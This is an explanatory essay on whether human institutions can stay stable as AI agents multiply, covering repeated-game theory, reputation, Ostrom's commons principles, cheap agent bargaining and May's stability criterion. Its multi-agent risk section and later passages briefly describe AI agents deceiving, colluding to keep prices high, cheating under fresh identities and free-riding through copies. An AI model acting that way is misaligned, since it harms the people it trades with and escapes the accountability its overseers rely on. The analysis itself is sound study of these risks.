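# Can human society absorb large numbers of AI agents? What institutional economics, complexity science and multi-agent research say about stability

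## What the question asks and how AI agents differ from people

Billions of strangers trade, queue, drive and settle disputes with one another using prices, laws, norms and organisations. People designed nearly all of these arrangements, or developed them gradually, with other people in mind. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and acts in the world with little direct supervision. It may book travel, write and run software, or haggle with a supplier. Several fields bear on whether the human arrangements will keep working once very many such agents take part. Institutional economics studies how rules and their enforcement make exchange possible. Complexity science studies how large systems of interacting parts behave. Multi-agent research, a branch of computer science, studies artificial agents that learn and act in the same environment.

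### Terms, and two small games

An agent, in the broad sense, is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, including a person, a firm or a program. Its principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts, such as a traveller who has software buy a ticket. People and AI agents that deal with one another form a mixed population. An institution, such as a court, a currency or a stock exchange, is a lasting set of rules that structures such dealings, together with the means of enforcing them. A norm is a shared expectation about how people ought to behave, such as waiting one's turn in a queue. People uphold it by approving of those who follow it and sanctioning those who don't. A convention is an arbitrary pattern that everyone follows because everyone else does.

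Driving on one side of the road is the usual example of a convention, and it can be described as a simple coordination game. Two drivers approach each other on an unmarked road. If both keep right or both keep left, they get home, which is worth 1 to each. If they choose different sides, neither gets through and each receives 0. Both-right is an equilibrium, a state in which no participant gains by changing behaviour alone, and so is both-left. Now suppose a driver meets others at random in a country where a share p keeps right. Keeping right is worth p on average and keeping left is worth 1 − p, so right is the better choice whenever p is above one half. Stability is the tendency of a system to return to its earlier state, or keep performing its function, after a disturbance, and here its limit is one half. If a disturbance leaves 80% of drivers on the right, the rest have a reason to return,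 but if it leaves only 40% there, those drivers have a reason to switch to the left. Newcomers who keep left therefore do not threaten the convention as long as more than half of all drivers still keep right.

The second game has an equilibrium that leaves everyone worse off than if they had all cooperated. Four people hold ten coins each and may put any number into a common pot. An organiser multiplies the pot by 1.6 and divides it equally, whatever each person paid in. If all four give everything, each ends with 16. But a coin in the pot returns only 0.4 to the person who gave it, so each does better by holding back. If one person keeps all ten while the others give everything, that person ends with 22 and the others with 12. If all four reason this way, each ends with 10. Economists call this a public goods game, and roads, clean air and honest reviews share some of its structure. Universal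 free-riding is a stable equilibrium here, so a stable outcome isn't necessarily a good one. A fine of more than 0.6 coins for each coin withheld would make contributing the better choice, provided that somebody can see who withheld and make them pay.

### Two ways to fail, and what success would be

"Destabilise" can mean a fast breakdown, such as a market crashing within minutes, a booking system jamming because too many programs query it at once, or people losing trust in messages because they cannot tell who sent them. Such failures do great damage, but they are visible, and somebody usually has a motive to repair them.

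It can also mean a slow drift, after which society still runs but no longer serves people. Courts still decide cases, firms make profits and prices clear markets, but the benefits and the decisions move away from people. Web publishing offers a small, current and disputed example. For decades site owners let search engines copy their pages and received readers in return. In *Content Independence Day, one year on*, a mid-2026 report from the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear say this exchange is breaking down because AI systems read the pages and answer the question themselves. They report that human visits to some of the most heavily crawled categories of site have fallen by as much as 40% in under a year. Cloudflare sells tools for blocking and charging AI crawlers, so it has an interest in this account, and readers who get a quick answer have also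 gained something. Still, an unwritten arrangement that paid people to write can weaken while the sites themselves keep working.

Successful absorption therefore requires three things beyond avoiding a crash. After a shock, markets, courts and public services would recover quickly enough, and with losses that people can bear. They would serve people at least as well as before, including those who have no agent of their own. And people would keep the practical ability to find out what agents are doing, change the rules, and withdraw agents from a task without bringing down the service. Absorption can succeed even if institutions change, as they did when licences, number plates and compulsory insurance were introduced to help roads absorb the motor car.

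### How many agents there are

There is no census of AI agents, only partial measures that each count something different. *The AI Agent Index* (2025), a catalogue of deployed systems, says the term "AI agent" has no widely accepted definition. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) still describes the field as difficult to track.

The most quoted measure is web traffic. Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience* (September 2026) reports that more than half of the traffic reaching sites on the company's network is now automated, and that AI agents are the fastest-growing part of it. *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right* (Osmonbekov, 2026) compares Cloudflare's June figure, 57.5% of web page requests, with 53% from Thales, a French technology group that says automated traffic overtook human traffic in 2023. No provider sees the whole web, and only a little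 over 20% of it uses Cloudflare. The company's measure also leaves out video, apps, gaming and email, according to VPNCentral's *Bots Now Outpace Humans in Cloudflare’s Web Page Traffic Data*.

Much of this traffic comes from crawlers, programs that copy pages in bulk and don't bargain with anyone. Osmonbekov cites data from the security firm HUMAN in which crawlers that gather training material make up 67.5% of AI-driven traffic. Traffic from agents that click links and fill in forms grew 7,851% in a year, or roughly eightyfold, but that figure doesn't show their share of the total. Detection filters also block some real visitors and miss some agents that imitate human browsing. The evidence supports the claim that most web page requests are automated, but not the claim that most visitors are AI agents.

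Direct counts of agents are scarcer. China had 4.95 million active agents in 2026 and could have 197 million by 2030, according to a national report summarised in TechNode's *China's active AI agents could reach 197 million by 2030, report says* (2026). The forecast implies that the number will grow about 2.5-fold each year. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) counted 177,436 tools that developers published between November 2024 and February 2026 for agents to use. It did so because little public data exists on where agents work.

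A third approach is to estimate how many agents the hardware could run. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, started with projected shipments for 2025 to 2027 of high-bandwidth memory, the component that limits production of AI chips. They converted these shipments into a number of chips and multiplied by the number of agents that one chip can run at once, defining an agent as one continuously running session of a model. With the most capable models, the hardware would supply the working hours of 140 to 700 million full-time employees. Since a session runs 168 hours a week and an employee works 40, that equals 33 to 167 million simultaneous sessions. With a cheaper model the figure is about 1.9 billion, which Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, presents as the upper bound. These are estimates of capacity, much of which could sit idle if data centres are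 built slowly or demand is weak. However, capacity is growing fast. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that the capacity to run agents rose far more than raw computing power, which grew 2.6-fold.

Agents still account for little economic activity. Osmonbekov reports an estimate from the data firm PitchBook that agents now handle about 1% of the roughly $20 trillion of work they could plausibly do, which would be $200 billion. The startup Forsy puts the value attributable to agents at $36 billion a year. The two firms measure different things, but the more than fivefold gap between their figures suggests that the economic size of agents is still poorly known.

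### What sets AI agents apart from human newcomers

Societies have absorbed large numbers of immigrants and corporations. A corporation has legal standing and can outlive everyone in it. AI agents differ from both in at least five ways.

AI agents can be copied. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) observe in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that once a developer has paid to train a model, it can spread that cost over millions of instances. An agent can also start copies of itself, give them parts of a task and combine the results. Many human rules allot things per head, on the unstated assumption that new participants are hard to create. Suppose that in the public goods game three people give ten coins each and the fourth player, an AI agent, gives none. The 30 coins grow to a pot of 48, which pays 12 to each player. If the agent's principal enters four more copies that also give nothing,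 the same pot pays only 6 to each of eight players. The principal then collects 30 coins, and the three contributors get back less than they put in.

AI agents act faster than people. Delay is an easily overlooked safeguard in human institutions, because it gives a clerk time to query an odd order and a crowd time to calm down. An agent that sends a thousand requests while a person writes one also changes what a queue or a complaints procedure can do.

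Many AI agents share an underlying model, so they may make the same mistake at the same moment. Human traders differ in upbringing, temperament and information, and their mistakes partly cancel out. But a repair to a shared model can also reach all the agents built on it at once, while schools and courts cannot correct people that way.

An AI agent's identity is easier to change than a person's. A person keeps one body and usually one name, so a bad reputation follows them. An operator can give an agent a new account, new instructions or a different underlying model, and it is not obvious which of these changes makes it a different agent.

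Finally, an agent has nothing of its own to lose, so fines and prison cannot punish it directly. Sanctions have to reach the principal, which works only when somebody can find the principal and the law holds them responsible. This link between agent and principal is still incomplete. Osmonbekov cites the PitchBook analyst Rudy Yang, who says agents cannot yet take full part in the online economy because nobody has solved payments and liability.

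### Whether agents already form a society

Some researchers also ask when a population of agents becomes a society in its own right. In *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) propose four necessary properties and support each with a case that lacks it.

Members must have individualised objectives, which they can pursue even against one another or the system. Agents that all want profit can still qualify. A planner, a coder and a reviewer that jointly write one program do not, because their roles exist only to serve the common product. A society also needs rules and governance. Agents scattered over the open internet that meet through improvised channels, with no shared protocol and no way to settle disputes, are only an aggregate. Autonomy requires that the agents themselves make the decisions. Trading algorithms on a stock exchange compete in large numbers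 under shared rules, but they execute strategies that their owners fixed in advance, so Lee and colleagues regard the exchange as a society of trading firms rather than of algorithms. The last property is scale and complexity, which means a large population whose members influence one another over time. Three agents haggling over a price are too few, and a chatbot with billions of users does not qualify either, because its instances form no lasting relations.

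By this standard, no agent society exists yet. One simulation reached 10,000 agents, but its designers gave them cooperative goals and fixed rules. Market experiments give agents competing goals but often include only two agents. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, is large enough, but its public record does not show how much the agents decide for themselves and how much their users tell them what to post.

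The definition is useful for judging experiments because it shows what each one left out, but it is too strict as a guide to danger. Trading algorithms fail the autonomy test and can still crash a market. Agents that meet on the open internet with no common rules lack the second property, which is why they are among the most likely sources of trouble. A mixed population of people and AI agents can also go wrong well before the agents form a society.

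### What could go wrong, and two outlooks

Hammond and colleagues, in their report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, sort the failures by what the agents want and by whether anyone wants them to cooperate. Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate among agents that have the same goal, like the two drivers who choose different sides. Conflict is such a failure among agents whose goals differ, and the public goods game belongs here. Collusion is cooperation where it is unwelcome, for instance when sellers' agents keep prices high together. Seven risk factors can lead to these failures:

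- Information asymmetries: some agents know things that others do not, which permits deception and can wreck a bargain that both sides wanted.
- Network effects: a small change in the agents or in their connections alters the behaviour of the whole group.
- Selection pressures: training, and the choices of those who deploy and use agents, favour undesirable behaviour.
- Destabilising dynamics: agents that adapt to one another set off feedback loops and become hard to predict.
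- Commitment and trust: agents cannot make promises that others believe, so gains open to both sides go unrealised.
- Emergent agency: harmless components combine into a group with goals or abilities that none of them had.
- Multi-agent security: groups of agents create new kinds of attack and new weak points.

Hammond and colleagues do not claim that their list is complete or that the factors never overlap, and they barely discuss the benefits of multi-agent systems. Their scheme also does not separate fast failures from slow ones. Network effects and destabilising dynamics mostly concern sudden breakdown. Selection pressures work gradually and could shift influence away from people without any single event that anyone would call a failure.

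Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) state the hopeful view most clearly in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*. They argue that human societies rely more on lasting institutional templates, such as courtrooms and markets, than on individual virtue, and that digital equivalents could govern far more agents than correcting models one at a time could. AI systems in government and business would check one another, with people remaining in the loop.

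Hammond and colleagues represent those who worry that developers test agents in isolation and then release them into a world where they will interact. Even agents that serve their principals faithfully can conflict when the principals' interests diverge, and errors that are tolerable in one agent can compound across a network.

Both camps want institutions built for agents, but they disagree about how far human institutions can serve as models and how soon the new ones will be needed. Evans and colleagues foresee hundreds of billions of agents, at least a hundred times Li and Bye's upper figure. Growth of 4.6-fold a year would close that gap in about three years, though that rate may not last. The model institution for Evans and colleagues is the courtroom, which works because "judge" and "attorney" are well-defined roles, whoever fills them. But people who abuse those roles can lose a licence,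 a salary or their liberty. If people keep to the roles only because of such penalties, assigning the same roles to software agents will not be enough to constrain them.

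## How rules and enforcement let strangers cooperate at large scale

A penalty keeps people to their roles only if somebody notices an abuse, knows who committed it and has a reason to act. Neighbours in a village can manage this among themselves, but strangers in a large economy mostly can't, and game theory explains fairly precisely why.

### Why the future has to count

The standard model is the prisoner's dilemma. Two traders exchange goods by post, and each can send what they promised (cooperate) or send a box of rubbish (defect). If both are honest, each gets R = 3. If both cheat, each gets P = 1. If only one cheats, the cheat gets T = 5 and the victim gets 0. Each trader scores higher by cheating whatever the other does, getting 5 instead of 3 against an honest partner and 1 instead of 0 against a dishonest one. Two self-interested traders who meet once will therefore both cheat. Good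 will can prevent this, but a trader who relies on it gets 0 if the other cheats.

Now suppose they trade repeatedly. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight that a trader gives to the next round compared with this one. It is low if the trader is impatient, or if the two may never meet again. Each trader stays honest until the other cheats, and then cheats for ever, a strategy that game theorists call grim trigger. Permanent honesty is worth

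3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ).

Cheating brings 5 once and 1 in every later round, which is worth

5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both by 1 − δ shows that honesty pays if 3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, which means δ ≥ 1/2. With letters instead of numbers, the condition is

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

When δ is the chance of another round, these traders can stay honest if that chance is at least 50%. *Cooperation in Large Societies* (Wolitzky, 2022), a survey of the theory, gives the general condition that the gain from cheating now must not exceed the discounted value of what the cheater later loses through punishment. Meeting this condition doesn't guarantee honesty, because permanent cheating is an equilibrium at every value of δ. The traders also need some reason to expect honesty from each other.

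### Why reputation weakens as groups grow

Suppose the same traders are in a market of N people, where everyone meets a random partner each round and remembers only their own dealings. A cheat loses the trust of only one partner, and the two meet again once every N − 1 rounds on average. The condition becomes δ ≥ 1 − 1/N, so the minimum δ is 0.5 for two traders, as before, 0.9 for ten and 0.999 for a thousand.

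But if everyone learns of every offence at once, all later partners can punish it, and the threshold falls back to one half however large the market is, so size matters mainly because information about cheating gets lost.

*Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (Kandori, 1992) showed that cooperation can survive even when people know nothing beyond their own experience. Everyone starts out honest, and anyone who meets a cheat cheats from then on. Cheating therefore spreads until it harms the person who started it, and this prospect deters people from cheating in the first place. The number of cheats can at most double each round, so cheating needs at least ten rounds to reach a thousand people and about twenty to reach a million. For any fixed discount factor δ, there is a group size at which the punishment arrives too late to deter cheating, but the delay grows slowly as the group gets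 larger.

People who cheat whatever happens are the greater threat to cooperation. Sugaya and Wolitzky studied large anonymous groups in which each member has a small, independent chance of being such a person. They found that average payoffs fall close to what they would be if everyone cheated, however patient the other members are. Wolitzky explains that a crowd with some cheats looks almost the same with one more, so no individual's honesty affects other people's behaviour enough to make being honest worthwhile. Recognising partners doesn't solve the problem if each pair rarely meets. Gossip can solve it, because traders who exchange opinions about everyone else learn more as the group grows.

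Online ratings are an organised form of gossip with two known weaknesses. The first is that raters fear revenge. On eBay in 2006 and 2007, sellers tended to rate buyers shortly after the buyers had rated them, especially when both ratings were negative, and in 2008 eBay switched to rating sellers only. The second is that people can return under a new name. In the condition above, P is what a cheat gets after being caught. If a cheat can rejoin and be treated like any other newcomer, P rises to 3 and the condition becomes δ ≥ 2/2 = 1, which no trader meets. Deterring cheats would then require a joining fee of 2/δ, a little more than the gain from one act of cheating, and honest newcomers would have to pay it too.

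*Trade Expansion and Contract Enforcement* (Dixit, 2003) models trade between partners separated by geographic, economic or social distance. Distant partners offer larger gains because what they have to exchange differs more, but traders meet them less often and hear less about their conduct. In this model, only close neighbours stay honest without outside enforcement, so honesty prevails everywhere only if the world is small. Paying for outside enforcement becomes worthwhile once the world is large enough. Middle-sized worlds do worst because they are too big to police themselves but don't yet gain enough from courts to justify the cost. Software can find trading partners anywhere without automatically spreading information about their conduct, so a rapid expansion could leave trade between agents in this middle range for a while.

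### Courts, rulings and the cost of making deals

Outside enforcement works only if the enforcers have a reason to do their job. Acemoglu and Wolitzky added to the model a specialist who can punish offenders but loses something by doing so. If ordinary members stop cooperating after any offence, the specialist gains nothing by punishing anyone. When punishment is effective enough, the best arrangement is for the specialist to punish offenders and for ordinary members to stop cooperating only if he fails to, which gives him a reason to punish.

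State enforcement also matters less than one might expect. *How Important is State Enforcement for Trade?*, which covers 157 countries over half a century, estimates that state enforcement of contracts raises international trade by about 15 to 38%. The effect is substantial, but it implies that most of this trade would take place without it, because of reputation and private arrangements.

Enforcement is a transaction cost, as are finding a partner, bargaining and checking the result. In 1937 the economist Ronald Coase used these costs to explain why firms exist. A bakery that employs a bookkeeper avoids having to find one and haggle over pay every morning. A firm grows until organising one more task inside it costs as much as buying that task on the market.

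Oliver Williamson argued that deals are most exposed to abuse when one side must invest in something useful only to the other. Once a supplier has built a machine that makes parts for a single carmaker, the carmaker can demand a lower price. A supplier who foresees this won't build the machine without a long contract, or will prefer to merge with the carmaker. Douglass North, who looked at whole societies, described institutions as the rules of the game, including formal rules such as statutes and informal ones such as customs, which reduce transaction costs by making the conduct of strangers predictable. He also stressed that bad rules can last for centuries because the people who profit from them defend them.

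In *What is Law?*, Hadfield and Weingast (2010) connect law with the problem of information. They write that scholars usually assume either that a government can impose penalties or that people have a natural taste for obeying rules. The first assumption does not explain how order arises without such a government, and the second does not explain where the taste comes from.

Hadfield and Weingast's model has one seller and two buyers. Suppose the seller gains 3 by short-changing a buyer, and each buyer's future business is worth 2. The seller profits from cheating if only the victim stops buying, which loses it 2, but not if both buyers leave, which loses it 4. But the second buyer cannot know what happened to the first. A third party that hears complaints and publicly declares an act wrongful gives both buyers the same signal to leave, so its rulings can deter cheating even if it has no police.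 This works only if the rulings are accurate enough and everyone reads them the same way, because a buyer who is unsure what a ruling means is also unsure whether the other buyer will join the boycott. They cite medieval Iceland, California during the Gold Rush and the merchant courts of medieval Europe as legal orders without a central enforcer.

### How communities govern a commons

Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, studied shared resources such as fisheries, forests and irrigation canals. It is hard to keep people out of such a commons, and what one person takes leaves less for the others. Many economists had expected users to ruin these resources unless a government or a private owner took charge. Ostrom and her colleagues screened more than 500 case studies and found many communities that had managed these resources well on their own.

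She first looked for particular rules that successful communities shared, and had to give up. The cases contained 27 kinds of rule about who may use a resource and 112 about what users may take and when. Regularities appeared only at a more general level, as eight design principles that long-lasting systems tended to follow and failed ones did not:

1. Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends.
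2. The rules suit local conditions, and people bear costs in proportion to their benefits.
3. Most of the people whom the rules affect can take part in changing them.
4. Monitors who are users, or who answer to the users, watch both people's conduct and the state of the resource.
5. Penalties start very low and rise for repeated violations.
6. Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply nearby.
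7. The government recognises the users' right to make their own rules.
8. Where the resource belongs to a larger system, people govern it in nested layers.

Under nested governance, farmers on one branch of a canal might settle their own affairs, while a body for the whole canal divides the water among the branches. Such a system can grow large because each group stays small enough for reputation to work, and only disputes between groups need a higher authority.

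The evidence for the principles is fairly good, though it comes mostly from small and medium-sized communities. Cox, Arnold and Villamayor-Tomás analysed over 100 later studies, and about two-thirds of them supported the principles. Data on 229 irrigation systems in Nepal confirmed an earlier finding that farmer-run systems tend to outperform government-run ones. The cases contradict the simplest theory in one respect, since Ostrom's team found no community that used grim trigger. Real communities punish lightly at first, which makes sense when some violations are honest mistakes.

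In the field many things vary at once, so Ostrom also ran laboratory experiments with the economists James Walker and Roy Gardner. Eight people each divided tokens between a safe market with a fixed return and a common pool, whose return per token fell as the group put more in. The group would earn the most with 36 tokens in the pool, but self-interested players would put in 8 each, or 64 in total. The pool's payoff was quadratic, so its surplus over the safe market was proportional to X(72 − X), where X is the number of tokens in the pool. At 64 tokens, the group would get only about 40% of the surplus available at 36.

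*Covenants with and without a Sword* (Ostrom, Walker and Gardner 2013, first published in 1992) reports that participants who could not talk did even worse than this prediction. When they could talk face to face between rounds, joint returns rose greatly, although everyone still decided in private and nothing enforced their promises. They used the announced totals to scold whoever had broken the agreement, without knowing who it was. In another version, players could not talk but could pay a fee to fine one another. They often did, sometimes apparently in revenge, and the expense substantially reduced their earnings. The best results came from groups that could talk and chose to adopt their own system of fines, which earned 90% of the optimum after fines were deducted.

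Rules imposed from outside and weakly enforced can work worse than no rules. Cardenas, Stranlund and Willis ran a similar game with villagers in Colombia who depended on real forests. In five villages they announced a limit on harvesting, with a 1 in 16 chance of inspection each round. Villagers there harvested more than those in five other villages, who had no limit but could talk to each other.

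### Where AI agents break the assumptions

All of these mechanisms depend on identifying offenders. Buyers can boycott only a seller they recognise, and Ostrom's first principle requires a known set of users. An operator who can start new agents under new names gets around both, and the entry cost of 2/δ in the trading example would have to apply to every name. Gossip also becomes unreliable if one person can write a thousand reviews through a thousand agents.

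Since an agent has nothing of its own to lose, the gain of 5 today and the payoff of 1 later go to its principal. The condition therefore still holds if the principal keeps one name and answers for everything done under it. Such a principal could be more reliable than a human trader, because a company that runs a million agents under one brand risks all its business when one of them cheats, if customers hold the company responsible. But if nobody can reach the principal, it can cheat without losing the later payoffs. Graduated penalties have a similar problem, because an agent that doesn't remember a warning won't change its behaviour unless its operator responds to it.

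Many agents will not meet the same partner again. An operator may start an agent for one purchase and then shut it down, which makes the agent's own δ zero. Future dealings can then influence its behavior only if its record is attached to something that lasts longer, such as the principal or the operator.

Fast trading can make cheating harder to deter if enforcement doesn't speed up too. If a cheat can continue for m rounds before anyone reacts, the condition becomes δᵐ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P). In the trading example, δ must be at least 0.93 for a delay of ten rounds and 0.9993 for a delay of a thousand. Faster trading also raises δ by bringing the next round closer, so speed alone need not make honesty harder to sustain. But when agents trade at machine speed and people handle complaints and court cases at human speed, an agent can complete its deals and abandon its identity before anyone has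 read the first complaint.

The theories of Coase, Williamson and North depend on the time people spend searching, paying attention and haggling. For an AI agent, these activities mainly use computing power, so the boundary between what firms do themselves and what they buy on the market may shift, and rules that relied on people's reluctance to haggle or complain may stop working. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, enforcers do their duty because they need what ordinary members contribute. If agents supplied most of the work and tax revenue a state depends on, citizens would lose some of their power over it, even while the courts kept running.

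Ostrom's findings depend on human psychology as well as on incentives. Her participants kept promises that nobody could enforce and reacted to scolding from strangers. Researchers have now run some experiments on shared resources to test whether AI agents do the same. *From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025) proposes Ostrom's principles as a way to align people and AI agents inside companies, but offers theory rather than a test. Software makes her third principle harder to apply. *Designing for Participation and Change in Digital Institutions* (Frey, Keegan and Krafft, 2019) observes that code enforces rules precisely but works badly in situations its designers didn't foresee, and that a small group with similar backgrounds usually writes it. The paper recommends that every digital institution define who may change its rules and how. AI agents that quickly find gaps in the rules would make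 such a procedure more urgent.

### Could cheap bargaining make society more stable?

Agents may strain enforcement, but they could also make cooperation easier. In *The Coasean Singularity?* (2025), Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues argue that agents may soon learn prices, negotiate, write contracts and monitor compliance at very low cost. People would then make deals that are not worth the trouble today, and firms would buy more of what they now produce themselves.

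Easier bargaining would also make some better market designs practical. One is deferred acceptance, a procedure from 1962 for matching two groups such as job seekers and employers. Each job seeker applies to their first choice. Employers provisionally keep the best applicants and reject the rest, who apply to their next choice, until no rejected applicant has anywhere left to apply. In the end, no job seeker and employer would both prefer each other to the match they have. The procedure needs long rankings that few people would bother to write, but an agent could derive them from an ordinary-language description of what someone wants. Agents could also ask awkward questions under rules agreed in advance, so that an applicant could learn about maternity leave without revealing an interest in it.

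Shahidi and colleagues treat the net effect of agents on welfare as an open empirical question, for several reasons. Applications that take no effort to send can overwhelm the people who must read them. Firms may respond to well-informed agents by making their prices harder to compare. Many economists expected the internet to remove price differences by making search easier, but it largely did not. A shop's own agent may steer customers towards whatever benefits the shop. Agents that know their principals' wishes could also help sellers charge each person as much as they will pay. Gondauri and Batiashvili (2026), in *The Agentic Economy*, add that agents bring new costs, such as those of correcting their errors and auditing their actions.

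Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to spread first in high-stakes dealings such as house purchases, where people already hire intermediaries. David Rothschild, an economist who commented on their paper, argues in *Economists can help ensure the AI disruption brings society to the good place* that the largest gains may come later, once firms rebuild their work around agents, from huge numbers of tiny transactions that no person would bother with, some worth less than a cent. Much depends on whether agents can deal with one another across an open market or only inside closed platforms, which are safer for now but whose owners could keep most of the gains. Rothschild also argues that agents should be compared with the people they would assist or replace, rather than with a perfect adviser.

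The paper's argument about efficiency can be extended to stability. Suppose a delivery firm's night vans cost each of 100 households €3 a week in lost sleep, and quieter vans would cost the firm €200 a week. The households lose €300 in total, so a deal in which they pay for quieter vans would leave €100 to share. If bargaining takes €2 of each household's time every week, it costs €200, which is more than the deal would gain, so nobody tries. If agents bargain for five cents per household, the cost is €5 and €95 of the gain remains. When fuel prices or delivery times change, the agents can adjust the terms the same day. Society would then settle many small conflicts before they became lawsuits or grudges, and return to a workable arrangement sooner after a shock. Agents could also carry the detailed information about past conduct that large groups need for reputation to work.

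However, quiet streets are a public good, so people still have an incentive to free-ride even when bargaining takes little effort. An agent that serves its household well will understate how much the household values quiet. Mailath and Postlewaite proved a general version of this in 1990. As Wolitzky summarises the intuition, people won't admit that they value a public good unless their answer has a large effect on whether the group gets it, or a small effect on what they pay. In a large group, no single answer has much effect on whether the group gets the good. The street would still need a rule that makes everyone pay a share, and someone to enforce it.

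Bargaining can also become too easy. Human negotiations end partly because people get tired and have other things to do. Shahidi and colleagues note that agents could start earlier, hold many negotiations at once and keep going for longer. If reopening a settled deal takes almost no effort, some principals will have their agents try whenever prices move in their favour. A supplier whose customer can demand a new price every day is back in the position Williamson described, and will not build the machine unless a court holds the customer to the contract.

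## Whether adding members makes a large system unstable

AI agents that can bargain with little effort or expense would let each participant deal with many more others and respond to them more often. A disturbance would then have more routes to spread along, but also more places that could absorb it. Ecologists were debating which effect is stronger long before AI agents existed.

Until the 1970s, most ecologists thought that complexity protects a system. *Are large complex economic systems unstable?* (Sinha, 2010) recounts that animal and plant numbers swung more widely in fields planted with a single crop than in varied wild communities. In 1972 Robert May, a physicist who had turned to ecology, proved that greater complexity makes a system with random links less stable. *Random matrix theory* (Baron, 2026) presents the proof as a deliberately provocative counterexample. Rainforests do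 persist, so something other than complexity alone must hold them together.

### May's criterion

Suppose that a system of S parts rests in an equilibrium. In an ecosystem each part is a species, and its state is the size of its population. If something pushes an isolated part away from equilibrium, it returns at rate 1, which means that the displacement shrinks by about 63% per unit of time. Now link the parts. The connectance C is the share of all possible pairs that directly affect each other, so each part has SC partners on average. Each effect is a random number, as likely to be positive as negative, with typical size σ. The displacement xᵢ of part i then changes at the rate

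−xᵢ + Σⱼ aᵢⱼxⱼ,

where aᵢⱼ is the effect of part j on part i. May showed that a large system of this kind is almost surely stable if σ√(SC) is below 1 and almost surely unstable if it is above 1.

The square root arises because random pushes mostly cancel. Someone who bets €1 on each of 100 coin tosses typically ends up about €10 ahead or behind. Similarly, a part that receives SC random pushes of size σ gets a combined push of about σ√(SC), while its own tendency to return pulls it back with strength 1. Disturbances die out if the pull is stronger and grow if the push is stronger, because the parts then keep one another moving.

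In a system of 1,000 parts with C = 0.01 and σ = 0.3, each part has about ten partners. The system is stable because 0.3 × √10 is 0.95, which is below 1. If the number of parts doubles at the same C, each has about twenty partners, the figure rises to 1.34, and a small disturbance doubles about every two units of time. But if the number of parts doubles while each keeps ten partners, C falls to 0.005 and the figure stays at 0.95. By this criterion, the system could grow to a billion parts and remain stable, as long as its parts average no more than eleven partners.

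A stable system can still be fragile. At 0.95, the slowest disturbances shrink at a rate of only 0.05, so recovery takes about twenty times as long as it would for an isolated part. Bouchaud (2024) explains in *The Self-Organized Criticality Paradigm in Economics & Finance* that random shocks also have larger effects near the edge of instability. In the simplest case, with one variable, halving the rate at which the system returns to equilibrium doubles both the recovery time and the variance of the fluctuations.

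If the parts return to equilibrium at rate d instead of 1, the condition becomes σ√(SC) < d. Speeding up everything equally does not affect stability. But if agents came to affect one another twice as strongly in each hour while the people who correct them worked no faster, σ√(SC) for the first system would rise from 0.95 to 1.90, above the limit of 1, even with no new members.

### Networks that are not random

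Critics objected early on that real networks are not random, and a system of two parts shows why this matters. Suppose A affects B with strength a, and B affects A with strength b. If a and b have the same sign, as with two traders who copy each other, the two reinforce each other's displacements, which grow once ab exceeds 1. If the signs are opposite, a disturbance passes back and forth and dies out, however strong the effects are. Fare dodgers and ticket inspectors are an example, because more dodging brings more inspection and more inspection reduces dodging.

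*Stability criteria for complex ecosystems* (Allesina and Tang, 2012) extended this reasoning to large networks. With C = 0.1 and σ = 0.5, a random network becomes unstable at 41 species. A predator-prey network, in which the two effects in each pair have opposite signs, becomes unstable at 303, and a network in which they share a sign becomes unstable at 15. The effects are equally strong in all three networks, which differ only in how the signs are paired. The table uses the paper's stability conditions for normally distributed effects to calculate how many partners, n = SC, each part can have.

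| Effects between parts | Condition for stability | Most partners if σ = 0.3 | Most partners if σ = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite signs in each pair | σ√n < 2.75 | about 84 | about 8,400 |
| Random signs | σ√n < 1 | 11 | about 1,100 |
| Same sign in each pair, positive or negative at random | σ√n < 0.61 | 4 | about 410 |
| All positive | 0.8σn < 1 | 4 | 41 |

When all effects are positive, none cancel out, so their total grows in proportion to the number of partners rather than to its square root. The difference is small for parts with a few strong links but large for parts with many weak ones. Many weak influences that could be harmless if they pushed in different directions can therefore be dangerous when they all push in the same one.

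Realistic structure doesn't always help. Allesina and Tang simulated predators and prey with C = 0.1 and σ half the rate of return. The largest network with at least an even chance of being stable had 314 species when they arranged the pairs at random, but only 149 when they used a standard model of who eats whom. Hubs, which are parts with far more links than the rest, can also reduce stability. According to *Stability of Degree Heterogeneous Ecological Networks* (2014), unequal numbers of links in a network with random effects multiply the term under May's square root by a factor ξ, which is about 1 when links are spread as evenly as chance allows and rises with inequality. The 1,000-part system above would become unstable once ξ exceeded 1.11, even with the same average of ten partners per part.

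Thorne (2026), in *Will a Large Complex System be Stable?*, replaces random matrices with a test that applies to any network whose effects are known. The test splits each pair of effects into a balanced exchange and a leftover imbalance. If A affects B by +0.5 and B affects A by −0.3, the exchange is 0.4 each way, with opposite signs, and the imbalance is +0.1 each way. The exchange only moves a disturbance around the system, so the system is certain to be stable if the combined imbalances are weaker than the rate at which its slowest part recovers. Thorne concludes that ecologists should ask which structures let a system stay stable as it grows, rather than whether growth destabilises systems in general.

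### Large shocks, and what counts as a part

May's analysis covers only small disturbances around an equilibrium. In the driving game, it would show that keeping right is stable, but not that the convention fails once fewer than half of all drivers follow it. The criterion also does not predict whether an unstable system will collapse, fluctuate indefinitely or settle into a different equilibrium that works well. It cannot be used to judge whether an equilibrium, such as universal free-riding in the public goods game, is worth preserving.

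Sinha argues that the result holds despite both objections. In later simulations, networks with clusters or hubs, and networks whose parts fluctuate regularly or chaotically, also became less stable as they grew more complex. Sinha also applies May's reasoning to a market of N traders, each equally likely to buy or sell and each reacting to a fraction C of the others. The balance between buying and selling breaks down once NCσ² exceeds 1, which is May's condition squared. This toy model uses no data, but it shows what the symbols could stand for outside ecology.

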